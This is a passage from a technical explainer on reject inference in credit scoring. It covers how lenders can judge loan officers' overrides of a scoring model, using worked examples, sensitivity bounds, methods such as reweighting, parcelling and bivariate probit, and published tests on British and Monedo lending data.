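The range will include zero for almost any lender. At equal acceptance rates, with n overrides of each kind and N loans, the earlier formula for Δ can be written using p, the default rate among the approval overrides, and q, the rate there would have been among the rejection overrides:

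Δ = (n / N) × (p − q)

Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, Δ could be anything from (n / N) × (p − 1) to (n / N) × p. This range includes both negative and positive values unless all or none of the people approved by override default. So when officers and the model accept the same number of people, override records alone cannot show whether the overrides raised or lowered defaults. The bounds in the bail study were also very wide.

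A lender that cares about profit may be able to tell whether its overrides helped without assuming anything about who would have defaulted. In the earlier profit calculation, the loans approved by override paid 25% interest and earned $87,500, while the 500 applicants rejected by override would have paid 10%. Even if all 500 had repaid, their loans would have earned only $50,000, so the overrides raised profit by at least $37,500, whatever D is. With a loss given default of 90%, the gain would still be at least $7,500. The lender does have to be right about the terms it would have offered the rejected applicants.

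### Showing that the model should change

Override records can also reveal a fault in the model itself. The method from Liu and colleagues mentioned earlier can show that an existing algorithm could be made more accurate or fairer without giving anything up. It works even if the people who made past decisions had private information.

One way to test an existing scorecard is to fill in every missing outcome in the way that most favours it, assuming that applicants it would approve would have repaid and those it would decline would have defaulted. If another rule still makes fewer mistakes for both demographic groups, without widening the gap in their acceptance rates, the scorecard can be improved, because any other outcomes would favour it less. The method also gives the largest improvement in accuracy that a new rule can guarantee for both groups.

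Suppose 100 applicants have the same recorded data and the scorecard would decline them all. Officers approve 80 of them, and 70 of those repay. Even if the other 20 would all have defaulted, declining the whole group would turn away 70 good borrowers to avoid 30 bad ones. If both mistakes are equally costly, the scorecard should approve this group, provided the change doesn't widen the gap in acceptance rates.

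This is possible because the two rules disagree about a group in which officers approved most people, so most of the outcomes are known. But when an analyst compares officers with a model, the rejection overrides never have outcomes, so the method can't show whether officers decide better than the model. It could still support the supervisors' view that frequent overrides are a reason to fix the model.

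Its conditions are fairly demanding. For every combination of recorded data, some accepted applicants must have repaid and others must have defaulted. A lender whose officers never approve applicants with very low scores can't meet that condition for them. The result also treats a default and a wrongly refused borrower as equally bad. A lender that considers a default ten times as bad would prefer to decline all 100 people in the example. Liu and colleagues are still developing software and have not yet published an application to real data.

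### How much riskier the declined applicants would have to be

The overrides in the running example reduced defaults only if the declined applicants would have defaulted at a rate above 12%, twice the 6% rate of their look-alikes.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, provide a general way to reason about such claims. They set a limit on how much default rates can differ between accepted and unaccepted applicants with the same recorded data. In the notation used earlier, where a is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for the rest, they assume that:

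lower(x) ≤ P(Y(accept) = 1 | a = 0, X = x) − P(Y(accept) = 1 | a = 1, X = x) ≤ upper(x)

Setting both limits to zero gives the same answer as assuming that outcomes are missing at random. Letting the declined applicants' default rate be anything from 0% to 100% gives the widest range again. The useful cases are between these two extremes.

In the running example, the limit is easiest to state as a multiple of the 6% default rate. "Within a factor of 2" means that declined applicants could have been anywhere from half to twice as risky as accepted applicants with the same scores.

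| Declined applicants' risk compared with look-alikes | Their default rate | Effect of overrides on the lender's default rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| **The same** | 6% | +0.50 |
| **Within a factor of 1.5** | 4% to 9% | +0.25 to +0.67 |
| **Within a factor of 2** | 3% to 12% | 0 to +0.75 |
| **Within a factor of 3** | 2% to 18% | −0.50 to +0.83 |
| **No limit** | 0% to 100% | −7.33 to +1.00 |

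The overrides raised defaults under any limit below a factor of 2, but under a higher limit they could have raised or lowered them. Rambachan and colleagues call the point at which a finding disappears its "breakdown" level. They illustrate it with personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored private information suggested that a credit score was more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They calculated how different the applicants without loans would have to be for this gap to vanish. Readers can then judge whether a difference of that size is believable.

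The break-even point in the running example is only an estimate. With 60 defaults among 500 loans, the default rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 15%. The declined applicants might therefore have needed to be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 times as risky as their look-alikes for the officers to break even. More data would narrow this range, but not the one that comes from the missing outcomes.

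The break-even threshold can also describe the officers' decisions. At that threshold, the odds of being declined are about 2.1 times as high for an applicant who would default as for one with the same score who would repay. Several older sensitivity analysis methods limit this kind of difference in selection. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit the difference in outcomes, because it can be hard to say how unrecorded information influenced past decisions.

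A lender also sees no repayments from people who were offered a loan and turned it down. These applicants may have found a better deal elsewhere, and so could be safer than average. If the lender doesn't separate them from the people its officers declined, it will need one limit to cover two quite different groups.

### Defending a limit

An analyst who chooses the limit after seeing the table could get almost any verdict. The lender should therefore set the limit beforehand and publish the break-even point with it, so that readers who disagree with the limit can still use the result.

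An analyst can start with the officers' written reasons. Suppose that 200 of the 500 rejection overrides cite a problem already in the recorded data, such as a recent missed payment, and that accepted applicants with the same problem default at 6%. The analyst might reasonably assume that these 200 would also have defaulted at 6%, giving 12 defaults. For the officers to break even, the other 300 would then need 48 defaults, a rate of 16%. The case for the overrides would depend on whether those 300 were almost three times as risky as similar applicants who were accepted. This reasoning holds only if the officers gave their real reasons, and an officer who disliked an applicant's manner may well have written down the missed payment instead.

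To gauge how much officers' information could plausibly add, an analyst could remove missed payments from the score and measure how well they predict default among accepted applicants whose remaining data are the same. Suppose people with missed payments default 1.6 times as often as people without them. For the applicants officers declined to have twice the default rate of similar applicants, the officers would need information that predicts default better than a missed payment does. That is a lot to expect from a general impression formed in a short interview, but it is plausible for an officer who spots forged payslips, so a lender should probably allow a higher limit for suspected fraud.

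The approval overrides also provide evidence of the officers' skill. In the earlier example, the model predicted that 15% of the applicants approved by override would default, and 12% did, so the officers picked people who were about a fifth less risky than predicted. Officers with that record might struggle to pick out applicants to decline who were twice as risky as predicted. Still, recognising a good borrower with a poor score may be a different skill from recognising a risky borrower with a good score, and the officers could be better at the second.

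The most direct evidence comes from outcomes the lender can observe for all applicants. Rambachan and colleagues show that a proxy outcome, such as default on other credit products, can justify a particular limit on how much riskier declined applicants are than accepted applicants with the same data. The chance assignment of applicants to different decision-makers can also justify such a limit. If the declined applicants later fell behind on their other debts only slightly more often than the accepted ones, it would be harder to argue that they were twice as risky. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the two kinds of default are related. A shop owner who never misses a mortgage payment might still default on a business loan, especially if the loan officer was right that the shop was about to lose its main customer.

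## Reject inference in credit scoring, technique by technique

Assuming a limit on how much riskier the declined applicants could have been still leaves a range of possible verdicts. Credit scorers usually want one number, or one outcome for each rejected applicant, so that they can build a score from all applications. Most reject inference techniques provide this by assuming that outcomes are missing at random. The rest assume something about how rejected applicants differ from accepted ones with the same recorded data.

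Researchers don't agree on what to call these techniques. "Augmentation" can mean giving accepted applicants extra weight, or adding rejected applicants to the data with inferred outcomes. Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, use "parceling" for what others call a hard cutoff. This section uses "parcelling" as Szepannek (2020) does in *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring*.

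### Three score bands

Suppose a second lender, separate from the one in the running example, sorts 3,000 applicants into three equal bands by score.

| Score band | Applicants | Accepted | Rejected | Defaults among accepted | Default rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 36 | 4% |
| **Middle** | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 48 | 8% |
| **Bottom** | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 30 | 15% |
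| **Total** | 3,000 | 1,700 | 1,300 | 114 | 6.7% |

The lender wants to know what share of all 3,000 would have defaulted if it had accepted everyone. The 6.7% is probably too low, because the top band makes up more than half of the accepted applicants but only a third of all applicants.

### Reweighting

Reweighting, the first meaning of augmentation, uses accepted applicants to stand in for similar rejected ones:

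1. Estimate each accepted applicant's probability of acceptance from the recorded data, P(a = 1 | X).
2. Give that applicant a weight of 1 / P(a = 1 | X).
3. Calculate the default rate, or fit the new score, using the weighted accepted applicants only.

With score bands, the weight in each band is 1 + (rejected ÷ accepted). This is about 1.11 in the top band, 1.67 in the middle and 5 in the bottom. Each borrower in the bottom band therefore represents themselves and four rejected applicants. The weighted defaults are 40 + 80 + 150 = 270, or 9.0% of the 3,000 applicants.

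This calculation assumes that outcomes are missing at random within each band and that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2019), which uses data from Crédit Agricole's consumer lending arm, points out that the second assumption fails in practice because lenders never accept some applicants, such as certain groups of students or unemployed people.

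Weighting also works poorly when some groups have a small chance of acceptance. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. The largest weight was 307, meaning that one borrower represented 307 applicants. After weighting, the bank's 4,000 borrowers provided only about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. Dropping the new customers reduced the largest weight to 50, but lenders need reject inference most for new customers.

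Reweighting also fails if the lender always follows its own rules. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, note that the acceptance model would then give every accepted applicant a probability of 1. No accepted applicant could stand in for the rejected ones. The technique therefore needs exceptions to the rules, and overrides supply many of them.

In the three-band example, suppose the model would accept the top two bands and decline the bottom one, so that all 200 borrowers in the bottom band are approval overrides. If officers picked them because of reassuring information that isn't in the data, they are safer than the 800 rejected applicants they represent, and 15% is too low an estimate for the band.

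Reweighting may be unnecessary when the aim is a new score. It leaves the bands' default rates at 4%, 8% and 15% and changes only how much each band influences the fit. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that if outcomes are missing at random and the score's formula can represent the true relationship, a large enough sample of accepted applicants leads to the right score without weights. Weights can help when the formula is wrong, for example when a straight line has to approximate a curve. They make the line fit better where the rejected applicants are, but the fit then relies heavily on a few borrowers.

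### Extrapolation, with or without a hard cutoff

Extrapolation starts by fitting a default model to accepted applicants and applying it to rejected ones. Hand and Henley's review, *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), treats extrapolation as one of three main classes of method. The model gives each rejected applicant a predicted probability of default, p̂(x), which techniques use in different ways.

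With a hard cutoff, the analyst chooses a threshold c and counts a rejected applicant as a default if p̂(x) ≥ c and as repaid otherwise. With a threshold of 50%, no rejected applicant in the three-band example counts as a default, because even the bottom band has a predicted rate of only 15%. The 114 recorded defaults then give a rate of 3.8% for all applicants, which is lower than the rate among accepted applicants. With a threshold of 10%, all 800 rejected applicants in the bottom band count as defaults and the rate rises to 30.5%.

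Both answers would be wrong even if the model's predicted probabilities were correct. If each of 800 people has a 15% chance of default, the expected number of defaults is about 120, but the cutoff can only give 0 or 800. Labelling each applicant by the likelier outcome may minimise wrong labels, but it is a poor way to count defaults.

In reclassification, the analyst labels the rejected applicants and refits the model to all applicants. The iterative version repeats both steps until the labels stop changing. The final labels can still be wrong, because each new model is fitted partly to the previous model's predictions.

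Some lenders skip the model and count every rejected applicant as a default. This would give 47.1% in the example. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) note that this approach relies on rejected applicants having a high enough default rate.

#### Fuzzy augmentation

Fuzzy augmentation enters each rejected applicant in the data twice, once as a default with weight p̂(x), the predicted probability of default, and once as repaid with weight 1 − p̂(x). A rejected applicant in the bottom band therefore adds 0.15 of a default. The 1,300 rejected applicants add 4 + 32 + 120 = 156 defaults, which brings total defaults to 270 and the default rate to 9.0%.

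Reweighting gives the same result because both techniques assign rejected applicants the default rate of accepted applicants in the same band. A fitted model that smoothed across the bands could give a slightly different figure, but it would still assume that outcomes are missing at random.

Fuzzy augmentation can leave a scorecard exactly as it was. Logistic regression, the usual method for building scorecards, chooses its coefficients so that this sum is zero, where p(x) is the model's prediction:

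Σ (outcome − p(x)) × x = 0

A rejected applicant's two weighted entries together contribute (p̂(x) − p(x)) × x. This is zero at the original coefficients because the weights are the model's own predictions, so refitting the same model to the larger dataset returns the same scorecard.

Another option is to draw each rejected applicant's outcome at random using the predicted probability. *Towards a Better Microcredit Decision* (2022) calls this Monte Carlo parcelling. It would also add 156 defaults on average, but individual runs would usually add about 133 to 179, so a result from a single run would depend partly on chance.

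### Parcelling

Parcelling lets the analyst assume that rejected applicants are riskier than accepted applicants with the same score:

1. Fit a default model to the accepted applicants and divide the scores into bands.
2. Calculate the accepted applicants' default rate in each band, PD.
3. Choose a multiplier, α, for each band.
4. Randomly label rejected applicants in the band so that they default at a rate of PD × α.
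5. Refit the model to everyone.

With α set to 1.5 in every band, the rejected applicants' default rates are 6%, 12% and 22.5%. This adds 234 defaults and brings the rate for all applicants to 11.6%. According to Szepannek, analysts typically use larger multipliers in riskier bands. Multipliers of 1, 1.5 and 2 would bring the overall rate to 13.5%.

Parcelling can therefore handle outcomes that are missing not at random, but only if the analyst already knows how much rejected applicants differ from accepted ones. Szepannek objects that the recorded outcomes can't be used to check the choice of α, as do Ehrhardt and colleagues. The α plays the same role as the factor in the earlier sensitivity analysis, but parcelling uses only one value, so it doesn't show how much the results depend on that choice.

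*Bound and Collapse Bayesian Reject Inference for Credit Scoring* (2012) also addresses outcomes that are missing not at random. Bound and collapse methods first find the range of default rates that the missing outcomes allow. In the bottom band, the range is from 3%, if all 800 rejected applicants would have repaid, to 83%, if all would have defaulted. The methods then collapse the range to one estimate using a model of which outcomes are likely to be missing. If that model implied a default rate of 22.5% among the rejected, the estimate for the band would be 21%, the same as parcelling with a multiplier of 1.5.

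### Why the answers differ so much

Every technique starts with the same 114 recorded defaults. They differ in how many of the rejected applicants they count as defaults:

| Technique | Top band, 100 rejected | Middle band, 400 rejected | Bottom band, 800 rejected | Default rate for all 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard cutoff at 50%** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.8% |
| **Reweighting or fuzzy augmentation** | 4 | 32 | 120 | 9.0% |
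| **Parcelling, α = 1.5** | 6 | 48 | 180 | 11.6% |
| **Hard cutoff at 10%** | 0 | 0 | 800 | 30.5% |
| **Every rejected applicant defaults** | 100 | 400 | 800 | 47.1% |

The bottom band has the most rejected applicants and the fewest borrowers to learn from, so small changes in assumptions have large effects there. But if the model would decline everyone in that band, none of its 800 rejections is an override. The rejections that override the model are the 500 in the top two bands.

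The two hard cutoffs give very different overall default rates, but both imply that none of those 500 people would have defaulted. Reweighting and parcelling differ by 78 defaults overall but by only 18 among the rejection overrides. An analyst judging overrides should therefore look at what a technique implies for the overridden applicants, not at its overall default rate.

### Modelling acceptance and default together

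The techniques so far either assume that officers have no useful private information or ask the analyst to say how useful it is. The economist James Heckman developed a method in the 1970s that tries to estimate it. His version was for continuous outcomes such as wages. Lenders use a later version for yes-or-no outcomes, known as the bivariate probit model with sample selection, which has two equations:

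default tendency = f₁(X₁) + ε₁

acceptance tendency = f₂(X₂) + ε₂

The model has one equation for default and one for loan approval. An applicant defaults if the value of the first is above zero and gets a loan if the value of the second is above zero. The lender sees whether the applicant defaults only if it makes the loan. X₁ and X₂ are the recorded data in the two equations, and ε₁ and ε₂ stand for everything else that affects default and approval. The model assumes that ε₁ and ε₂ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ.

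For judging overrides, ρ matters most. If it is negative, officers' unrecorded reasons for accepting people tend to go with a lower risk of default, so their private information is useful. If it is zero, those reasons don't predict default. If it is positive, officers tend to reject the safer of two applicants who look the same on paper.

Many values of ρ can fit the same data. In the middle band, the lender accepted 60% of applicants, and 8% of those accepted defaulted. Correlations of +0.3, 0 and −0.3 can all reproduce those two figures exactly, but they imply default rates of about 3%, 8% and 18% among the rejected applicants. We can't tell from this band's data which correlation is right.

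#### The exclusion restriction

To estimate ρ credibly, the analyst needs a variable that affects acceptance but has no effect on default, given the other recorded data. This requirement is called an exclusion restriction because the variable appears in the acceptance equation but is excluded from the default equation.

Suppose the lender had spare funds in March and accepted 60% of the middle band, then ran short in April and accepted 50% of a similar group of applicants. If 8% of the March borrowers and 7% of the April borrowers defaulted, there were 4.8 defaults per 100 applicants in March and 3.5 in April. The ten extra loans per 100 applicants in March therefore produced 1.3 extra defaults, a rate of 13%. The applicants the lender accepted only when it had spare funds were riskier than the others it accepted, which points to a negative ρ.

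This is evidence about applicants near the margin. For the 40% whom the lender rejected even in March, the model relies on the assumed normal distribution. Without a variable like the lender's spare funds, it relies entirely on the assumed shape of the equations.

Such variables are hard to find on an application form, because lenders mostly collect information that they expect to predict default. Banasik and Crook chose variables for their two equations by stepwise regression, which adds or drops variables according to how well they predict. The variables they used only in the acceptance equation included the number of weeks since the applicant's last County Court Judgment. This could plausibly also affect repayment, and if it does, the estimate of ρ will be wrong.

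#### When the two equations help

According to Banasik and Crook, this model may improve on an ordinary one when officers override the old score using information that predicts default and that the new model doesn't contain. Otherwise, outcomes are missing at random despite the overrides, and the second equation adds nothing.

The model also doesn't help when a lender automatically rejects people using data that the new default model leaves out. If the lender turns down everyone with a court judgment, for example, outcomes are missing not at random. But the acceptance rule is fully known, so ε₂ is zero and there is no correlation with default to estimate. The model therefore suits officers' discretionary overrides better than fixed policy rules.

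### Shadow variables

Another approach reverses the exclusion restriction by using a shadow variable, which predicts default but has no effect on acceptance once we account for the applicant's outcome and other recorded data.

The analyst can use a shadow variable to check the weights used in reweighting. This time, the analyst lets the probability of acceptance depend on whether the applicant would default, then finds weights that make the accepted applicants' average shadow variable match the average for all applicants. Suppose the shadow variable tends to be higher for people who repay. If officers were good at spotting likely defaulters, accepted applicants would have a higher average than applicants as a whole, and the analyst would have to give more weight to borrowers who defaulted to make the averages match. The size of this correction shows how selective the officers were.

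Bücker co-wrote a 2013 study of the German bank's data that used the number of months at the current address, which seemed a good choice because it was the characteristic least related to acceptance. In a new analysis, Bücker finds that it hardly predicts default either, with a test statistic of 0.33 compared with the usual standard of about 10. The 2013 study estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for someone who would repay than for an otherwise identical person who would default. Bücker now gives an approximate 95% range of 1.6 to about 630,000 times.

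None of the bank's other characteristics would have worked. Four of the 13 showed no clear effect on acceptance once the outcome and the other data were accounted for, but none of those four predicted default well. Bücker proves that we should expect this when a lender accepts people using a score designed to predict the same outcome. Any characteristic that helps predict default and is available to the score will affect the score, and therefore acceptance.

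Bücker's calculations suggest that a lender can't get around this with characteristics that the score uses only a little. As he gradually shifted more of a characteristic's effect into a form that the score couldn't represent, such as a curve that a linear score misses, the characteristic's usefulness for predicting default and its influence on acceptance fell together. It became a usable shadow variable only when its entire effect took that form. Overrides don't solve the problem, because they make acceptance depend on applicants' characteristics in additional ways.

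### Self-learning and generative models

More recent techniques borrow from semi-supervised learning, a branch of machine learning that trains models on a mixture of cases with and without known outcomes. The simplest is self-learning, in which a model labels the cases it is most confident about and then learns from its own labels. In their 2019 paper, Kozodoi and colleagues adapt it to lending as follows:

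1. Remove the rejected applicants who are most and least similar to the accepted ones.
2. Fit a simple logistic regression to the accepted applicants and use it to score the remaining rejected ones.
3. Label the safest α% as good and the riskiest αθ% as bad. (Here α is a share of applicants, not the multiplier used in parcelling.)
4. Add these people to the data, refit the model and repeat, keeping the score thresholds from the first round, until no one else passes them.
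5. Train a more flexible model on the combined data for use with new applicants.

Ordinary self-learning assumes that accepted and rejected applicants come from the same distribution. Kozodoi and colleagues recognise that a lender's screening makes this false, and that early mistakes can spread through later rounds. They use the filter in step 1 to reduce those mistakes. They set θ above 1 to add more bad cases than good ones, because they expect rejected applicants to default more often.

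The labels may help a model separate good applicants from bad, but they aren't estimates of how many people would have defaulted. If α were 5% and θ were 2, the first round applied to all 1,300 rejected applicants in the three-band example would add 65 good cases and 130 bad ones. Two-thirds of the added cases would be labeled as defaults, although the predicted default rate for the rejected applicants as a whole is 12%.

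A semi-supervised support vector machine places the boundary between good and bad borrowers where there are few applicants. It assumes that the two groups form reasonably separate clusters. This is doubtful in lending because, as Banasik and Crook note, accepted applicants who default are unlikely to look radically different from those who repay.

#### Learning from the distribution of applicants

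Generative models describe how applicants' data arise as well as how those data relate to default. A simple version assumes that people who repay form one cloud of data points and people who default form another. Rejected applicants help locate the clouds even though their outcomes are unknown. The analyst estimates each rejected applicant's chance of belonging to each cloud, uses those estimates to adjust the clouds, and repeats. This uses the data more efficiently than a model of accepted applicants alone if the assumed clouds are realistic, but Ehrhardt and colleagues warn that the method can introduce additional bias if they aren't.

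Mancisidor and colleagues use neural networks to allow for more complicated patterns. Their model includes hidden variables, z, that summarise the features behind an applicant's recorded data, x. For an accepted applicant with a known outcome, y, training maximises B(x, y), a lower bound on the log probability of that combination of data and outcome. It uses a bound because calculating the probability exactly would mean summing over every possible value of z.

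For a rejected applicant, the network considers both possible outcomes and maximises:

Σ q(y | x) × [B(x, y) − log q(y | x)], summed over y = repaid and y = default

Here q(y | x) is the network's estimate of each outcome's probability. Like fuzzy augmentation, the formula counts a rejected applicant under both outcomes, but the network adjusts the probabilities during training, along with its description of good and bad applicants, instead of fixing them in advance. The second term discourages the network from moving these probabilities close to 0 or 1 too easily.

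Despite its complexity, the model still assumes that outcomes are missing at random, because it has no equation for the lender's decision to accept or reject an applicant. Two applicants with identical recorded data get the same predicted chance of default, even if an officer rejected one of them after spotting a forged payslip.

#### Learning from the rejections themselves

In *RMT-Net*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) train one neural network to predict both rejection and default. The more likely an applicant is to be rejected, the more the default prediction draws on what the network has learned about rejection. This assumes that rejected applicants default more often than accepted ones. In support, they show that rejected applicants at Lending Club, an American online lender, had worse records on paper. In 2018, for instance, their average credit score was 632, compared with 702 for approved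 applicants.

But rejected applicants can be riskier overall without being riskier than accepted applicants with the same data. Reweighting the three-band example gives a default rate of 12% among rejected applicants and 6.7% among accepted ones, even though the two groups have the same rate within each band. The assumption behind RMT-Net and the higher share of bad cases in self-learning are therefore both compatible with officers having no useful private information.

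Using rejections to predict default is also partly circular when the aim is to judge the officers. Filling in missing outcomes from experts' own decisions has the same problem.

### Judging overrides needs different things from building a scorecard

A scorecard mainly has to rank applicants correctly, and a technique can do that while getting default rates wrong. Parcelling with a multiplier of 1.5 in every band ranks the three bands in the same order as reweighting, so a lender would approve the same bands first. But it increases the estimated defaults among rejected applicants by half.

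Scorecard builders may also have good reason to leave some bias in place. Kozodoi and colleagues (2024) argue that trying to remove all bias can add enough noise to make predictions worse. They designed their extension of self-learning to put predictive performance first. That is reasonable for a score, but anyone estimating how the declined applicants would have done can't ignore bias in the same way.

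In the original running example, the overrides reduced defaults only if D, the number of defaults there would have been among the 500 rejection overrides, is above 60. If every one of those applicants had a predicted default rate of 6%, the techniques would give these results:

| Technique | D | Effect of the overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard cutoff above 6%** | 0 | 60 more defaults |
| **Reweighting or fuzzy augmentation** | 30 | 30 more defaults |
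| **Parcelling, α = 1.5** | 45 | 15 more defaults |
| **Parcelling, α = 3** | 90 | 30 fewer defaults |
| **Hard cutoff below 6%** | 500 | 440 fewer defaults |

The hard cutoffs only reproduce the two ends of the range obtained with no assumptions. Parcelling favours the officers only when the multiplier α is above the break-even value of 2, so the choice of α determines the verdict. If the lender asks its loan officers to choose α, as experts on rejected applicants, they will in effect be judging their own overrides.

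Reweighting is more useful here than its problems with the German bank might suggest, because the analyst can ignore the 3,500 people whom both the officers and the model declined and reweight only the 6,000 whom the model would approve. Officers accepted 5,500 of those, so the average weight is only 1.09. Plenty of these accepted borrowers resemble the 500 whom officers declined, except perhaps near the cut-off, where overrides may be more common. But the similar borrowers' default rate shows how the declined applicants would have done only if the officers had no useful private information.

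The two-equation model is the only established technique covered here that tries to measure such information from repayment data and an exclusion restriction. For overrides, the acceptance equation should describe the officers' decisions about people the model would approve. Including the model's automatic rejections would mix the officers' judgement with the lender's rules. The exclusion restriction would still require something that changes whom officers approve without affecting repayment.

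Kozodoi and colleagues' 2024 paper also proposes a method for evaluating a score rather than training one. The method repeatedly draws outcomes for rejected applicants using prior beliefs about their default rates, then averages the resulting performance measure. An analyst could do the same for D, and the result would reflect chance variation as well as the recorded defaults. But if the prior beliefs put the declined applicants' default rate at 6%, D would still average 30.

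### Using the techniques in hiring

An employer can apply most of these formulas by replacing acceptance with hiring and default with a poor outcome, such as leaving within 90 days. Reweighting would count a hired candidate more heavily if people with similar applications were rarely hired. Parcelling would assume that rejected candidates would have left more often than hired candidates with the same test score. Bücker's proof applies to selection in general, so it also suggests an employer will struggle to find a shadow variable among the data its hiring model already uses.

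Heckman's original version may suit employers better than the one lenders use, because many job outcomes are continuous. An employer could model output per hour or months in the job without deciding what counts as a failed hire. It would still need an exclusion restriction, such as a temporary change in the number of vacancies that had no effect on how well new employees performed.

Reweighting is likely to be harder in hiring than in lending. An employer that hires 20 of 1,000 applicants would have to give its hires an average weight of 50, so a few unusual employees could determine the result. A lender can usually approve two good applicants, but an employer with one vacancy must reject one of them. A candidate's chance of being hired therefore also depends on who else applied, and the acceptance model needs to account for the competition for each vacancy as well as the candidate's own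 data.

Employers also have less outside information than lenders, who can sometimes use a credit bureau score or the outcome of a previous loan to infer whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Employers generally have no equivalent shared record of job performance.

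## How reject inference performs when it can be checked

In the running example, estimates of D, the number of the 500 rejection overrides that would have defaulted, range from 0 to 500 depending on the reject inference technique. The lender can't check any of these estimates against its own records. But a few researchers have had repayment data on people a lender would normally have declined, and they used it to test whether reject inference improves scorecards. It usually helped a little or not at all. These tests are also limited evidence about overrides, because in both of the main datasets a model alone determined who counted as rejected.

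### A lender that accepted almost everyone

In 1997 a British lender gave a credit product to virtually everyone who applied during a fixed period, to learn how all its applicants would behave. It also recorded whether its existing model would have accepted each person. *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (Banasik, Crook and Thomas, 2003) compared a score built only on the people the model would have accepted with one built on all applicants. At the lender's usual cut-off, the two scores classified people almost equally well.

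Crook and Banasik (2002) used the same data in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* to test reweighting and a version of extrapolation with a hard cutoff. They counted an account as a default if the lender passed it to debt recovery within 12 months. The lender's model would have accepted about two-thirds of applicants. Crook and Banasik built one score that ignored the other third, one that reweighted the accepted applicants to represent that third, and one that used every applicant's real outcome.

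They then tested all three scores on 4,069 applicants they had set aside and calculated each score's AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.782 for the score that ignored the rejected applicants, 0.784 for the one built on everyone, and 0.777 for the reweighted one.

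Perhaps a lender that accepts two-thirds of applicants doesn't lose enough information for reject inference to matter. To imitate stricter lenders, Crook and Banasik built a new acceptance model from Scottish applicants and used it to score 9,668 English and Welsh ones. They treated only the best 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% as accepted.

| Share treated as accepted | Default rate among them | AUC, ignoring the rest | AUC, reweighted |
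|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 10.8% | 0.782 | 0.737 |
| **40%** | 15.1% | 0.793 | 0.710 |
| **60%** | 21.6% | 0.801 | 0.792 |
| **80%** | 28.0% | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| **Everyone** | 33.4% | 0.805 | 0.805 |

Reweighting did the most damage when the lender was strict, which is also when reject inference is most needed. Ignoring the rejected applicants lowered the AUC more when the researchers recoded every characteristic as a set of yes-or-no variables. At 20% acceptance, the score built only on accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.807 for a score built on everyone. Reweighting again made the score worse, lowering its AUC to 0.709.

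The default rates in the table are more relevant to overrides than the AUCs because D is a number of defaults. With 20% accepted, the accepted applicants defaulted at 10.8% and the remaining 80% at 39%. A score built on the safest fifth, which contained few of the defaults, still ranked the whole pool quite well. So a technique can rank applicants well and still get the rejected applicants' default rate wrong.

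Crook and Banasik's results also suggest that the default rate is the harder part to infer. At 20% acceptance, the score that ignored rejected applicants classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for the score built on everyone. When the researchers set the cut-offs using the true default rate of the whole pool, the gap shrank from 3.5 percentage points to less than one, so most of the loss had come from not knowing how many people would default.

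Extrapolation is supposed to estimate the overall default rate by classifying each rejected applicant as good or bad. It left the share of correct classifications at 69.8%. Crook and Banasik call the technique "both useless and harmless", because it barely changed the score and its estimate of that rate wasn't accurate enough to help.

### A lender that approved some loans at random

Kozodoi and colleagues had a more recent dataset from Monedo, the microlender mentioned earlier, which lent to customers in Spain. It covers 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 rejected ones and 1,967 that the company approved at random. Among the accepted borrowers, 39% fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

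Monedo had historically accepted 20–40% of applicants. If that range and the 39% applied to the period of the random sample, the people it normally rejected would have defaulted at roughly 73–84%. Even so, counting every rejected applicant as a default produced the worst scorecard when Kozodoi and colleagues compared ten training methods on the random sample, which no lending decision had filtered. The right-hand column below shows the share of borrowers who would default if the lender used each scorecard to accept its top 20–40% of applicants.

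| Method | AUC | Default rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignore rejected applicants** | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| **Count them all as defaults** | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| **Bivariate probit** | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| **Hard cutoff** | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| **Parcelling** | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| **Reweighting** | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| **Extended self-learning** | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Reweighting, which had failed on the 1997 data, did slightly better this time than ignoring the rejected applicants. Extended self-learning, which labels only a carefully chosen minority of rejected applicants, did best, with about 18 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans. It beat every alternative on all four measures Kozodoi and colleagues used, but they invented the method, so an independent test would be useful.

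The bivariate probit model, which is meant to estimate how much private information influenced past decisions, did much worse than ignoring the rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty with thousands of noisy characteristics and to the close relationship between acceptance and default that an accurate scorecard creates. A two-step version with a more flexible default model did about as well as ignoring the rejected applicants.

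### Neither lender's data contained overrides

Crook and Banasik reconstructed decisions that a model had made without overrides, and Monedo's approval process was fully automated. So neither dataset includes applicants whose outcomes are missing because an officer noticed something that the recorded data left out.

That should have favoured techniques that assume outcomes are missing at random. When a model alone makes the decision, the assumption holds as long as the analyst has the data the model used. The techniques still gained little. Even if one had estimated the rejected applicants' default rate perfectly, we wouldn't know how it would do with people whom officers had declined after a conversation or a look at their payslips.

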